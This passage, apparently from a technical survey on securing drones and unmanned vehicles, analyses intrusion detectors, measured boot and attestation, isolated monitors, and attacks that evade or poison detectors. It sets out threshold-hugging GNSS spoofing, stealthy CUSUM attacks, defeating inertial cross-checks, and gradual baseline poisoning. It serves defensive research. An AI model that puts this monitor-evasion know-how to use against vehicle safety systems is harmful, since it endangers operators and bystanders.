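
The false alarm rate was 2.3 percent in every row, because it depends only on how a normal drone appears to the monitor. A higher threshold catches more attackers but raises more false alarms. To miss only 1 percent of attackers who are active a fifth of the time, the threshold has to be 0.9993, which raises the false alarm rate to 7.1 percent. If the monitor misreads 5 percent of states instead of 1 percent, the false alarm rate rises to 30 percent. A threshold of 0.045 is enough for a reckless attacker and keeps the false alarm rate below 0.05 percent.

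The miss rates are probably overstated. Mitchell and Chen simulated compliance scores and fitted a beta distribution with one adjustable parameter, which gives a very broad curve, rather than counting missed attackers. An attacker who is active a fifth of the time scores about 0.79 on average, and in long simulated runs the score should stay close to that, well below the threshold. But the fitted curve puts 23 percent of cases above 0.9. A monitor that watched for long enough should miss far fewer attackers.

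An attacker who breaks the rules less than about 9 percent of the time has an average score above 0.9, so longer observation would not help detect it unless the threshold were also raised. The drone with dormant firmware breaks no rules before the set date, so it would get a perfect score until then.

All of these results come from simulation. Khanfor and colleagues report that BRIoT, a later system based on the same idea, identified known and unknown misbehaviour when its developers tested it on an unmanned aircraft.

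### Attacking a military vehicle from inside its own network

Kaasen, Grov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, tested attacks on a real vehicle, a tracked THeMIS that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment calls Tor. Tor's components communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a publish-subscribe network. Programs called nodes publish messages on named topics, such as the brakes, and every node that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. The researchers assumed that an adversary had compromised one component before the mission, perhaps through a supplier. The other components would accept that component's messages as genuine.

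The team first tried its attacks in a simulator, because some could have broken parts of the vehicle. It then ran some of them on Tor from a computer connected to the internal network. False messages about the generator made it shut down and restart repeatedly until the researchers stopped the attack. False emergency-stop messages halted the vehicle, and the operator had to take a specific step to regain control. False brake messages also stopped the vehicle. Flooding the network with junk data froze the operator's video and cut off telemetry.

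Some of the vehicle's defences worked. Tor's software ignored drive commands while the brakes were on, so the motors did not push against the brakes. Flooding the network with ROS messages had no noticeable effect on control, and the researchers could not explain why.

ROS 2, the current version, has optional security features that authenticate nodes, encrypt messages and restrict access to topics. Kaasen and colleagues could not enable or test these features because the manufacturer's software was locked. They expect the features to have little effect on most of the attacks, since a compromised component would already have the keys and permissions it needed. *Securing Swarms* (2025) also cautions that these features do not guarantee security on their own.

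The researchers recorded network traffic during the simulated attacks and labelled 317,000 packets as malicious and 18,000 as benign. They used 70 percent of the data to train a decision tree, which sorts packets through a series of simple tests. On the rest, the tree missed less than 1 percent of malicious packets and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of benign ones. They also trained an anomaly detector on benign traffic alone. It predicted each packet's destination and flagged unlikely ones, with 99 percent accuracy.

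These results show that the attacks leave traces in the traffic, but they are weak evidence of how well detection would work on a mission. About 95 percent of the packets were malicious, so a program that labelled every packet malicious would also be right about 95 percent of the time. The decision tree was tested on the same kinds of attack it was trained on. Kaasen and colleagues doubt that their benign traffic was realistic and think better data would weaken the results considerably. Their catalogue of attacks is more useful, because designers of signature-based detectors have had little to work from.

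### What the high accuracies measure

Many studies of machine-learning detectors for drones report accuracies or similar scores above 95 percent. Khanfor and colleagues list one system with an F1 score of 0.988 and another with 0.96. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks caught), and a perfect score is 1. However, both scores come from recordings of ordinary computer networks. The dataset behind the higher score, NSL-KDD, is a cleaned-up version of one from a 1999 competition.

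None of the seven network datasets in the survey's main list comes from a drone. Drone traffic differs from office traffic because it contains short control messages, bursts of telemetry and losses from radio interference. Khanfor and colleagues therefore treat results from these datasets as indicative rather than as evidence that a detector is ready for use. They suggest training a detector on general data and then adjusting it with a small amount of drone traffic.

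Some recordings from real drones do exist. *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025) uses traffic from three consumer models, the DJI Spark, the DBPower UDI and the Parrot Bebop. It also uses 33,102 samples from a DJI Tello that combine network data with physical measurements. Combining the two types of data seems to help. In another study that Khanfor and colleagues describe, a detector that used 37 network features and 16 physical ones reached an F1 score of 0.96 and outperformed detectors that used only one type. Data for ROS vehicles are scarcer still, and *Securing Swarms* gives this as one reason there has been little work on detecting intrusions in these vehicles.

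Tufekci and Tunc avoided the problem of office data by building a drone and attacking it. Their detector runs on the drone's companion computer and reads messages in MAVLink, the protocol that carries commands and telemetry. It examines 20 messages at a time with a neural network that retains information from earlier messages, and it considers whether the drone is taking off, flying a mission or landing. It labels each group of messages as normal or as one of four attacks: GPS spoofing, altered commands, replayed messages or a flood of traffic. The researchers flew each of the five scenarios ten times, collecting about two hours of data, and report 98.08 percent accuracy.

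There are several reasons to doubt this figure. The test data contained the same four attacks as the training data, so the experiment did not test whether the detector could recognise a new one. Each group of 20 messages shares 15 with the next, and the researchers do not say whether they kept whole flights apart when they divided the data. If they did not, most of the test messages were also in the training data. When they trained the network faster, it scored 100 percent on the test data, and they rejected that version as overfitted, meaning too closely fitted to its training data. An overfitted network should do worse on independent data, so a perfect score suggests that the training and test data were very similar.

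The scores are also suspicious because a program that gave the same answer every time could get the same ones. If 98.08 percent of the test data belonged to one class and the program always chose that class, its precision and F1 score, weighted by class size, would be 0.9620 (0.9808²) and 0.9713. Those are exactly the values in the paper. A simpler network that the researchers used for comparison had an accuracy of 96.45 percent, and its other scores fit the same formula almost exactly.

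This does not prove that the detector ignored the attacks. Two programs that always gave the most common answer would get the same score on the same data, so the explanation works only if the two networks were tested on different data. Ten flights for each scenario should also have produced a more even mix. Separate results for each attack would settle the question, but the paper does not give them.

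Its measurements of processor load and power use are more informative. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer common on home-built drones, the detector used 3.5 of the four processor cores. It raised average power from 2.75 watts to 5.07 with no attack and to 6.02 during a flood of traffic. On a Jetson Nano, which has a graphics processor, the detector used one core and raised power from 3.22 watts to 4.24. The motors of a typical quadcopter draw far more than that, so the effect on flight time should be small. The load on the Raspberry Pi's processor matters more, because it leaves little capacity for collision avoidance or image recognition. The detector took about a quarter of a second to respond, mostly because it had to wait for 20 messages.

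### False alarms per hour

A detector that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 percent of checks on normal data produce a false positive, the result is

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

A detector that makes ten checks a second and handles 99.9 percent of normal data correctly would raise 36 false alarms an hour. At the Norwegian decision tree's 5 percent false alarm rate, it would raise 1,800. To keep to one an hour, it could wrongly flag only about 0.003 percent of checks.

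Errors tend to come in groups, so requiring two positives in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, the probability of a false pair would be 0.001 × 0.001, or about one false alarm every 28 hours. But a weak radio link can disturb many consecutive messages, and when successive checks share most of their data, one odd message can affect several checks.

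Short tests cannot show that a detector's false alarm rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms in two hours of normal flight, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 an hour, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours would take about 300 hours of flight without any. Designers could let the detector keep learning from ordinary flights to reduce its errors, but an attacker can exploit that too.

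### Measured boot, attestation and signed missions

Checks of the software itself avoid much of this uncertainty, because a program either matches the approved version or does not. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh recommend measured boot and attestation before each mission. The process usually works like this:

1. When the drone is switched on, a small program in read-only memory runs first. Software updates cannot change it.
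2. This program calculates a hash of the next program to run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes.
3. It records the hash in a protected register and only then starts the next program, which does the same for the one after it. The chain continues until it covers the autopilot firmware and its main settings.
4. A maintenance computer sends the drone a random number.
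5. Protected hardware on the drone signs the random number and the contents of the register with a secret key that the drone's other software cannot read.
6. The maintenance computer checks the signature and compares the register with the value for approved software. If they match, it sends the mission or lets the motors start.

The first three steps are measured boot, and the last three are attestation. Software can add to the register but cannot overwrite it, because each new value depends on the previous one:

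new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

where H is the hash function. Altered firmware therefore cannot erase the record of itself, since the previous program made that record before the firmware started. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an answer that the drone gave when it was still clean. Secure boot is a related method that checks each program's signature and refuses to start a program without a valid one.

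These checks can detect tampering with the inspection drone. If someone altered its firmware between the factory and the customer, the firmware's hash will not match the expected one, and the maintenance computer will block the mission even if the drone flies normally. An operator can use the same check to look for altered firmware across a fleet after an intrusion.

Mission files need separate protection because people often load them through the same cables and memory cards as firmware. The planner's computer hashes the waypoints, permitted areas and payload instructions, then signs the hash with a private key. The drone checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if anything has changed. The signed data should also include the drone's identity and a mission number, or an attacker could load a genuine file made for another drone or an earlier mission.

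Maintenance records can provide further clues. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh list a firmware version that changes unexpectedly, a programming device with a new serial number, and a drone that starts in recovery mode with no maintenance on record. On memory cards, they recommend looking for hidden files and for mission files that have changed without a logged edit.

### What these checks miss

Attestation confirms only that software matches a reference, which may itself be unsafe. If a contractor hides malicious code in the official firmware before the manufacturer approves it, the manufacturer will sign the altered version and every drone running it will pass attestation. Likewise, an intruder in the planning computer can get a harmful route signed as genuine. The drone can limit the damage by checking the route against its own fixed rules, such as a maximum distance from the power line.

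Measured boot also covers only the components it measures, and a GNSS receiver or motor controller may have its own firmware outside the chain. Sharifi and colleagues add that the keys and verifying computers will be hard to manage in large fleets, and that unreliable radio links make attestation unreliable during flight.

The biggest gap in measured boot is that it records only what the drone loaded at start-up, so it misses an attack that exploits a flaw ten minutes later. Hashing the program again would not catch some of these attacks, because they leave the program unchanged and make it run its existing instructions in an order its developers never intended.

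*C-FLAT* (2016) attests the path that a program takes. As the program runs, C-FLAT combines its jumps and function returns into a single fingerprint, and a verifier checks whether that fingerprint belongs to a permitted path. Loops make this harder because they can repeat a different number of times on each run. The paper demonstrates the method on a syringe pump, whose program is much simpler than an autopilot's. A program can also follow a permitted path while processing false data, for example if an attacker changes a coordinate in memory without altering the order of instructions.

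Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, developed a form of attestation for autonomous vehicles and similar machines that must carry out missions in real time. They tested a prototype on five platforms and asked 21 developers to try it.

### Checking a computer that may be compromised

Software on a compromised computer cannot reliably report that the computer is compromised. An intruder with full control can stop the detector, give it false data, change its output, or leave it running and send messages that bypass it. Tufekci and Tunc's detector has this weakness because it runs on the companion computer, which is exposed to the network.

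Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, make the same objection to DATUM, a monitor that checks MAVLink commands against written rules. Someone who controlled the drone's operating system could bypass DATUM by sending commands straight to the autopilot. DATUM checks that the drone's state is suitable before it passes on a command, because some commands are valid in form but dangerous at the wrong moment, such as opening a parachute during a climb. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025), which introduced DATUM, found that the extra delay and memory use were small in absolute terms in a simulated mission with 100 waypoints.

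One answer is to isolate the monitor. Amorim and colleagues used seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to put the network software in one compartment and DATUM and the autopilot in another. seL4's developers have proved mathematically that a program in one compartment cannot interfere with programs in another except through channels the designer allows. An intruder in the network software can still send harmful commands, but those commands must pass through DATUM.

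In simulation, the system detected all three attacks in the study: the parachute command, an unsafe combination of control settings and a confused upload of waypoints. Isolation and monitoring together raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4, and used about 46 megabytes more memory in each case. DATUM accounted for only a quarter of a millisecond, and most of the rest came from the way messages passed between compartments. The delay should be acceptable for operator commands, though the study did not measure it on a flying drone.

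The test shows that a monitor can enforce rules written for known attacks, but not how many other dangerous commands those rules would miss. Strict rules can also block a legitimate manoeuvre. In an example from Amorim and colleagues, a skilled pilot opens the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash.

This design also assumes that the autopilot is sound, so it would not detect the inspection drone's hidden code. *M2MON* (2021) instead places its monitor beneath the autopilot's operating system. Flight software controls sensors, radios and motors by reading and writing memory addresses assigned to them. M2MON takes over the processor's privileged mode and intercepts those operations, so the autopilot can no longer reach the hardware directly. *M2MON* uses this monitor to build a firewall for hardware access and a protected version of the Kalman filter that estimates the vehicle's state. On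 a real vehicle, the monitor added 8.85 percent to running time.

A monitor like this can block an operation even if the autopilot's code is malicious, but only if it has a rule that forbids the operation. The monitor must also be genuine when the vehicle starts, which measured boot can check. The owner must still trust the read-only program and the chip that holds the key. These are much smaller than an autopilot and Linux together, so they are easier to inspect, but attestation cannot reveal a chip that someone altered during manufacture.

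## Attackers who learn how the detector works

Researchers usually test a detector against attacks fixed in advance, but an adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the detector. For example, if the inspection drone's GNSS test has a threshold of 3.2 metres, such an attacker will keep the false position less than 3.2 metres from the predicted one.

### What attackers know and what they can change

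Attackers who know nothing about a detector have to guess how large an error they can introduce without raising an alarm. If they know its type, they know its general weakness. For instance, a cumulative sum detector never responds to a constant error below its allowance. If they also know the detector's settings, they can calculate the largest error that raises no alarm.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) draws similar distinctions for water supply systems. The white-box attacker knows the detector's model, its current estimate of the system and its exact thresholds. The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and cannot experiment on it because a failed attempt might raise the alarm.

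An approximate copy of a detector can be almost as useful to an attacker as the real one. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) tests this on data from an industrial hydraulic rig. It measures harm as how far an attack moved a prediction about the rig's condition, in standardised units. When the attacker had full knowledge of the models, the median harm was 0.155. When the attacker built copies of the same design, some of them trained on only a tenth of the data, the median ranged from 0.058 to 0.156.

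The attacker's control over the sensors also matters. Erba and colleagues found that unless the attacker controlled at least 95 percent of the values, replaying recorded normal readings led to more alarms because the replayed values no longer matched the genuine ones. Attacks that respected the relationships between sensors were much better at evading detection. In one system, changing the readings of four of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

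Some attackers can also choose when to attack. If a detector resets its score at fixed intervals, or its predictions get worse during landing, they have a reason to wait for the reset or the landing.

### Can an outsider learn a detector's limits?

Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so every detector must tolerate some error. The amount depends on how the vehicle normally behaves, so anyone who observes enough normal behaviour can estimate a fixed detector's limit and keep an attack within it.

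Detectors clearly need some tolerance. As Quinonez and colleagues point out, a vehicle with a perfect model of its own motion would not need sensors at all. A detector with a better model needs less tolerance, so how much an attacker can do undetected varies a great deal between detectors.

It is less clear that an outsider can observe the tolerance, because a drone flies the same way with a threshold of three metres as with one of five until something sets off the alarm. An attacker may be able to read the settings from the software, test an identical drone, or record normal flights and repeat the designers' calculation. These methods work best against mass-produced vehicles. In tests of the control-invariant detector, a model fitted to one drone running PX4 made sizeable errors when the same type of drone ran ArduPilot.

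Even an attacker who knows the threshold may find it hard to stay below it. Suppose the threshold is 3.2 metres and the attacker adds a constant 0.8 metres, a quarter of that, to the drone's genuine GNSS readings. The readings still contain their usual noise, but the offset shifts them closer to the threshold on one side, so the noise pushes them over it more often. At five readings a second, the test would raise more than 20 alarms an hour instead of one. An attacker who replaces the readings completely can avoid this problem, but must know what the detector currently predicts.

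### Stealthy attacks on eight vehicle systems

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) tested the argument on a real drone, a real rover and two simulated vehicles. In 2020, Dash and colleagues extended the work to eight vehicles: two real drones, one real rover and five simulated ones. They attacked vehicles protected by control invariants or by a detector based on an extended Kalman filter.

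The attacker had a lot of access and could record the controller's inputs and outputs, read the program on board, replace some of the software libraries it used and alter several sensors at once. But the attacker could not change the firmware, take full control of the operating system or delete its logs. The attacker knew which kinds of detector to expect, but not the vehicle's exact shape, its control settings or its mission.

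To find out how many missions an attacker would need to observe, the researchers recorded 20 for each vehicle. They fitted a motion model to five missions, tested it on five others they had set aside, and added more missions one at a time. The model stopped improving after five to seven missions. For control invariants, they calculated the detector's time window from the recordings. For the Kalman filter, they added noise to sensor readings in simulators and timed the updates to the filter's covariance matrix, which tracks the uncertainty of its estimates. They calculated the threshold from the error that built up within each window.

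They then tried three attacks. One added false data to the sensor readings in small amounts to push the vehicle off course. Another delayed sensor readings for less than the detector's window, which slowed the mission. The third began when a drone changed mode, for example to land, because the models' predictions were then off by up to 14 degrees and the detectors had to tolerate larger errors. The table shows the results for the real vehicles.

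| Vehicle | Distance | Deviation with control invariants | Deviation with Kalman filter | Extra time from delays | Crashes on landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk drone, ArduPilot | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m | 30% | 2 of 5 |
| Pixhawk drone, PX4 | 50 m | 12.5 m | 10 m | 33% | 2 of 5 |
| Sky Viper drone | 50 m | 15 m | 13 m | 33% | 4 of 5 |
| Aion R1 rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m | 65% | not tested |

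Dash and colleagues think the Sky Viper crashed more often because it weighs only 150 grams, against nearly two kilograms for the Pixhawk drone.

The largest deviation, 160 metres on a five-kilometre mission, occurred in a simulation where the attack altered both position and attitude control. Altering only one still caused a deviation of more than 100 metres. A course error of less than two degrees is enough to cause the 160-metre deviation, but it would take a delivery drone to the wrong building. Dash and colleagues say that the deviation grew almost linearly with distance, but it was far from proportional. In the 2019 study, it was 30 metres after 100 metres of flight and just over 100 metres after five kilometres. Scaling up results from the short real flights would therefore greatly overstate the deviation on long ones.

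These results warrant caution. The designers of control invariants assumed that attackers could not reach the program on board, and an attacker who can replace its libraries could probably do worse than nudge the vehicle. The experiments measure how much error the thresholds allow, not how easily an outsider could exploit it. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that producing the same effects with sound waves would be harder. They describe replacing the libraries through a Linux feature, but the Pixhawk hardware ran a different operating system, NuttX, so it is unclear how they did this on the real vehicles.

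The experiments also give weaker evidence that attackers can learn thresholds than that they can learn motion models. The researchers calculated the thresholds with a procedure a defender might use, rather than discovering the settings of a detector someone else had configured. A defender who chose a stricter threshold might catch an attacker who relied on that procedure.

The detector may also have been looser than the original algorithm. For the Sky Viper, Dash and colleagues report a roll threshold of 81 degrees over 2.6 seconds, and their false data changed angles by up to 45 degrees at a time. If the detector had used the mean squared error, as the original algorithm does, a threshold of 81 would allow a steady error of only nine degrees, and a 45-degree discrepancy would raise an alarm within about a tenth of a second.

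Ordinary safety features sometimes stopped the attacks too. When false data pushed a drone too far off its path, its fail-safe made it land, ending the mission. Dash and colleagues consider this a limitation of the attack, but note that an attacker might want to force a landing at a chosen spot.

### How much harm fits below the threshold

Dash's experiments show that an attack too weak to raise an alarm can still do significant harm. How much depends on the detection threshold and on what else can correct the vehicle's position. The case for RIDS included the argument that such attacks do little harm, which was reasonable for a small indoor robot but does not hold in general.

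One of Dash's own simulations supports this. Replacing a rover's limit on roll angle with a much tighter limit on steering rate, 2.5 degrees over 4.2 seconds, reduced its deviation over 50 metres from 14 metres to four.

Quinonez and colleagues calculated the worst an attacker could do against a cumulative sum without setting off the alarm. The attacker raises the score to the threshold with one large error, then holds the error exactly at the allowance. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5, as in the earlier example, the first error can be 6 and every later one can be 1, because the score then stays at 5 and the alarm never sounds.

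An error of that size can still move a vehicle a long way. Suppose the units are metres and the Kalman filter corrects its position by a tenth of each residual. At five readings a second, the attack shifts the estimated position by half a metre a second, or 30 metres a minute, even if it doesn't change the estimated velocity.

Quinonez and colleagues argue that such an attacker could crash a drone protected by the older linear, windowed design without raising an alarm, and that SAVIOR is more resilient. When Dash and colleagues tried their false-data attack on SAVIOR, it still caused significant deviations without raising an alarm, but they were about half as large as with the other two detectors.

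The two groups disagree about detectors based on extended Kalman filters. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about the attacker. Quinonez and colleagues assume that at least one combination of sensor and motor still reveals the attack, while Dash's attacker can alter several sensors and replace software. A claim that a detector is resilient therefore means little without a description of what the attacker can access.

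### Getting past comparisons between sensors

Inertial sensors are a useful check on GNSS because an outsider cannot easily read or alter them. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) describe an attacker who gets around this by attaching a spoofing device with its own inertial sensor to the vehicle. The device moves with the vehicle, so it can estimate what the vehicle's sensors measure and adjust the false GPS signal to match. It also accounts for how earlier false positions have shifted the vehicle's estimate.

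In experiments based on PX4, Jung and Yoon injected false values without triggering detection. The attack worked despite slight differences between the readings of inertial sensors of the same model. This result weakens the assumption that inertial readings are secret. However, someone has to attach the device to the vehicle first, and an inspection before take-off might find it. The experiments also tested checks on motion but not checks on signal strength or direction, which might detect a transmitter on the vehicle's own body.

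Combining more sensors does not necessarily solve the problem. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied GPS spoofing against self-driving cars that combine several sensors to work out their position. Preparing the attack offline with the paper's method took at most half a day and gave average success rates above 80 percent.

Chebolu and colleagues offer a general explanation for such failures. A detector may respond when any single data source changes, but not when several change together in a particular way. If that combined change also affects an important decision, an attacker can do harm while the detector barely responds. Two GNSS receivers that drift together are a simple example.

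Chebolu and colleagues score each group of data sources by the least evidence an attacker would have to reveal to cause a given amount of harm. Defenders should check low-scoring groups first. On the hydraulic rig, one detector caught 82.8 percent of random changes to single channels, with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. But in 64.7 percent of the combinations of decision and compromised channels examined, an attacker could make a small harmful change with virtually no effect on the detector.

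The score also depended on the attacker's goal. With the same detector and the same two compromised channels, the evidence needed for a given harm differed more than 400-fold between a decision about the rig's cooler and one about its accumulator. By analogy, a detector might protect a drone's height well but its sideways position badly, so a single detection rate could hide a serious weakness.

When the researchers used the score to choose which cases to examine first, they found a median of four real failures in the first ten checks, compared with none in random order. A simpler method, which ranked cases by how strongly the sources affected the decision, also found four. The score's main advantage is that it shows which changes the detector barely monitors. The data came from the rig and from crop records, so these percentages are not estimates for vehicles.

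### Automated and AI-assisted attacks

Much of the preparation for these attacks could be automated. Dash and colleagues outlined a malicious program that would record a vehicle's missions, fit the motion model and calculate the thresholds without human help. They did not build it, but their early measurements suggested that it would add little to the vehicle's computing load. Without it, an attacker would have to repeat the work for each type of vehicle, because a model of one drone does not fit another.

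Erba and colleagues built an attack that uses a neural network to make abnormal sensor readings look normal. They trained the network without access to the detector's internal details. It produced each set of false readings within milliseconds, and the researchers ran the attack in real time on an industrial test system. The attack also worked against several types of neural-network detector.

A drone's sensors update faster than those of most water systems, and an attacker may have only a radio or a loudspeaker to influence them. Better AI would make the false readings easier to design, and AI agents that find software flaws could also help an attacker get into the vehicle. So defenders should not count on the attack taking too much work to prepare.

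### Defences and what they cost

Dash and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each flight mode, so that the large errors of landing do not loosen the limit in level flight. Lowering every threshold would raise more false alarms. They did not test the idea. It should reduce how far an attacker can slowly push a drone off course on the way to its destination, but it would help less during landing, when the threshold would still have to be loose. An attacker might also force a mode change, for instance by jamming the command link so that the drone lands.

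**Physical watermarking.** The vehicle can add a small secret signal to its own commands, such as a random wobble in its roll angle. Genuine gyroscope readings will then contain the wobble, but replayed or invented ones will not. If the wobble changes each reading by an amount a, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the number of readings needed for a reliable test is roughly

N = (8σ / a)²

This gives about a one in 30,000 chance of error in either direction, if the noise is normal and independent. A wobble a quarter as large as the noise requires 1,024 readings, or about four seconds at 250 readings a second. Halving the wobble makes the test take four times as long. A larger wobble wastes energy and may blur the camera's pictures.

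Watermarking is much less practical for GNSS. A one-degree tilt held for a second moves a drone about nine centimetres. If the receiver reports its position five times a second with an uncertainty of 0.8 metres, the same formula gives a detection time of more than 15 minutes.

A watermark also fails if the attacker can copy it or leave it intact. Someone who adds a slow drift to genuine readings leaves the watermark's wobble intact. Dash's attacker could read the commands that contain the wobble, and Jung and Yoon's device would move with the drone and measure it directly.

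**Randomised checks.** A detector can vary its threshold unpredictably. Suppose the GNSS test uses a threshold of four standard deviations for most readings, but three for a randomly chosen tenth. An attacker who holds the error at 3.5 standard deviations will set off the alarm after an average of ten readings, or two seconds. To avoid detection indefinitely, the attacker has to stay below three.

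Randomising the threshold causes about six false alarms an hour instead of one. A fixed threshold with the same false alarm rate would be about 3.6 standard deviations, so randomisation reduces the largest error an attacker can safely cause from roughly 2.9 metres to 2.4. This modest gain disappears if the attacker can read the random choice from the drone's memory. Dash and colleagues suggest varying the length of the detector's window in a similar way, which might expose delays that an attacker has timed to fit a fixed window. They left this for future work as well.

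Designers can also change the vehicle itself, which security researchers call moving-target defence. The designers of the control-invariant detector suggest regularly switching the vehicle to a different set of control settings and having it make a few test manoeuvres. An attacker who did not know the new settings would probably produce readings that did not match them. However, the manoeuvres take time and energy, and engineers would have to make sure that the vehicle stays stable with every set of settings. An intruder in the control software could also read the new settings.

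Adding a sensor makes an attack harder if the attacker cannot influence it along with the others. *Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks whether a vehicle's sensors perceive the same physical surroundings, and reports that it added little overhead. The choice of sensor also matters. In Chebolu's crop data, one detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible groups of data sources. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to two groups, and a further check on the planted area eliminated the remaining blind spots.

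For the inspection drone, a camera that recognises pylons would help more against spoofing than a second GNSS receiver, but it would add weight, use power and need a map.

### Testing a detector fairly

Quinonez and colleagues propose testing a detector against an attacker who knows how it works and chooses the false readings that do the most damage without raising an alarm. The test measures how far the vehicle strays or whether it crashes. This is more informative than a detection rate, because a detector can miss many tiny attacks without endangering the vehicle, or catch nearly all random attacks and still miss the few that would cause serious harm.

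A fair test also needs a stated false alarm rate, since any detector can limit an attacker by raising alarms constantly. Researchers should say which sensors and software the attacker controls, and they should attack the whole system, including its fail-safes and any secret or random checks. If the attack runs as code inside the autopilot, they should also test whether a real radio or sound signal could achieve the same precision. Without that test, the result describes a worst case for the detector and doesn't estimate what an outsider could do.

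Few studies of vehicles have run such tests. The experiments on control invariants and RIDS used attacks fixed in advance. Mitchell and Chen went further with BRUIDS, but even their more cautious simulated attackers did not aim for the threshold. In August 2020, Quinonez and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no previous work on drones had considered stealthy attacks, although *Out of Control* had presented such attacks in December 2019. In 2025, Jung and Yoon found that most studies of GPS attacks still ignored detection.

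Ordinary evaluations can miss weaknesses in a detector, as research on industrial plants shows. Erba and Tippenhauer attacked four detectors presented at leading security conferences. Three failed against simple false signals that an attacker could produce without knowing the plant's physics. In some cases, a constant reading reduced recall to zero, even though a person looking at the data could have noticed it.

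## Detectors that learn from data an attacker can influence

Poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the detector itself, which is possible because many detectors keep learning after delivery.

Operators have good reason to retrain a detector on new data, because both normal behavior and attacks change. A heavier camera changes how an inspection drone responds to its motors. Winter brings stronger gusts, worn bearings add vibration, and a software update can change the pattern of messages on board. New kinds of attack also appear. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites an industrial example in which two datasets from the same test plant, recorded at different times, differed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer.

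### The updating dilemma

The argument that updating is dangerous has five steps:

1. What counts as normal changes over a vehicle's life.
2. A detector that never changes will therefore raise more false alarms, unless its designers loosen the threshold and let more attacks through.
3. A detector that does change needs recent data from the vehicle, usually data that nobody has checked.
4. An attacker can supply some of those data, for instance by spoofing GNSS too weakly to raise an alarm.
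5. The detector can therefore learn that an attack is normal.

A common precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm, but a patient attacker can still keep false data below the alarm threshold. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes the same risk in industrial plants, where an attacker who controls a few sensors changes their readings slowly until the system records them as normal. Defenders can do more about where the data come from, by checking data before the detector learns from them and limiting how much any one source contributes.

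### A detector that adds attacks by itself

Farrukh and Khan (2021), in *An Autonomous Self-Incremental Learning Approach for Detection of Cyber Attacks*, propose a detector for drones that learns new attacks without human help. It works as follows:

1. A neural network labels each record of network traffic as normal or as a known attack.
2. An anomaly detector, which has learned only from normal traffic, checks every record that the network labelled normal.
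3. Records that pass both checks go into memory as normal examples and overwrite older ones when the store is full.
4. Records that the anomaly detector flags go into memory as a new class of attack.
5. The system retrains the network on a mixture of the new class, normal traffic and old attacks, for which it keeps 10,000 examples per class.
6. It tests the new version on stored data and discards it if recall has fallen by more than two percentage points.

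Farrukh and Khan tested the design on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a set of 16 million records from an ordinary computer network, with no drone traffic. They withheld one attack, infiltration, from the training data. The neural network mistook 94 percent of it for normal traffic, but the anomaly detector flagged all of it. After retraining, the network correctly identified 80 percent of the new class and did about as well as before on the old ones.

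The 100 percent detection rate came with a 6 percent false alarm rate, and each false alarm becomes a training example. At those rates, if a drone handles 100,000 normal records and 100 attack records, about 98 percent of the "new attack" class will be normal traffic. The last step is meant to catch this. When Farrukh and Khan deliberately presented normal traffic as an attack, recall on normal traffic changed by eight points and the system rejected the update.

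The test is weaker against an attacker who chooses the examples the system learns from. Suppose emergency landing commands make up 0.5 percent of the normal test data. If an attacker gets the system to learn these commands as an attack, recall on normal data falls by only half a point, so the update passes, and the drone may then treat its own operator's command as hostile. The test also compares each version only with the one before. In the update that Farrukh and Khan accepted, recall on normal traffic changed by 1.8 points. Ten updates that each lowered recall by 1.8 points would all pass, even though recall would fall by 18 points in total.

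An attacker can also do the opposite and send traffic that barely passes both checks, gradually filling the store of normal examples with it. The anomaly detector limits how far this can go because the published design never retrains it. Without retraining, however, the detector will go out of date, and the system will treat its false alarms after a change of payload or software as new attacks.

### Threshold creep

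The gradual version of poisoning is easiest to see in a detector that learns a single number. Suppose the inspection drone keeps a baseline for the usual size of its GNSS residual and raises an alarm when a reading exceeds the baseline by more than two metres. After each reading it updates the baseline:

new baseline = 0.99 × old baseline + 0.01 × new reading

If every reading is an amount d above the current baseline, the baseline rises by 0.01d with each reading. Raising it by D therefore takes D / (0.01d) readings.

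| Height of each reading above the current baseline | Readings needed to raise the baseline by one metre | Time at five readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1,000 | 200 s |
| 0.5 m | 200 | 40 s |
| 1.0 m | 100 | 20 s |

With a baseline of one metre, a residual of 3.5 metres sets off the alarm. If an attacker keeps each reading half a metre above the current baseline, the baseline reaches two metres after 40 seconds and the same residual no longer sets it off. The attacker has to keep raising the readings as the baseline rises, because a constant reading of 1.5 metres would pull the baseline towards 1.5 metres but never above it.

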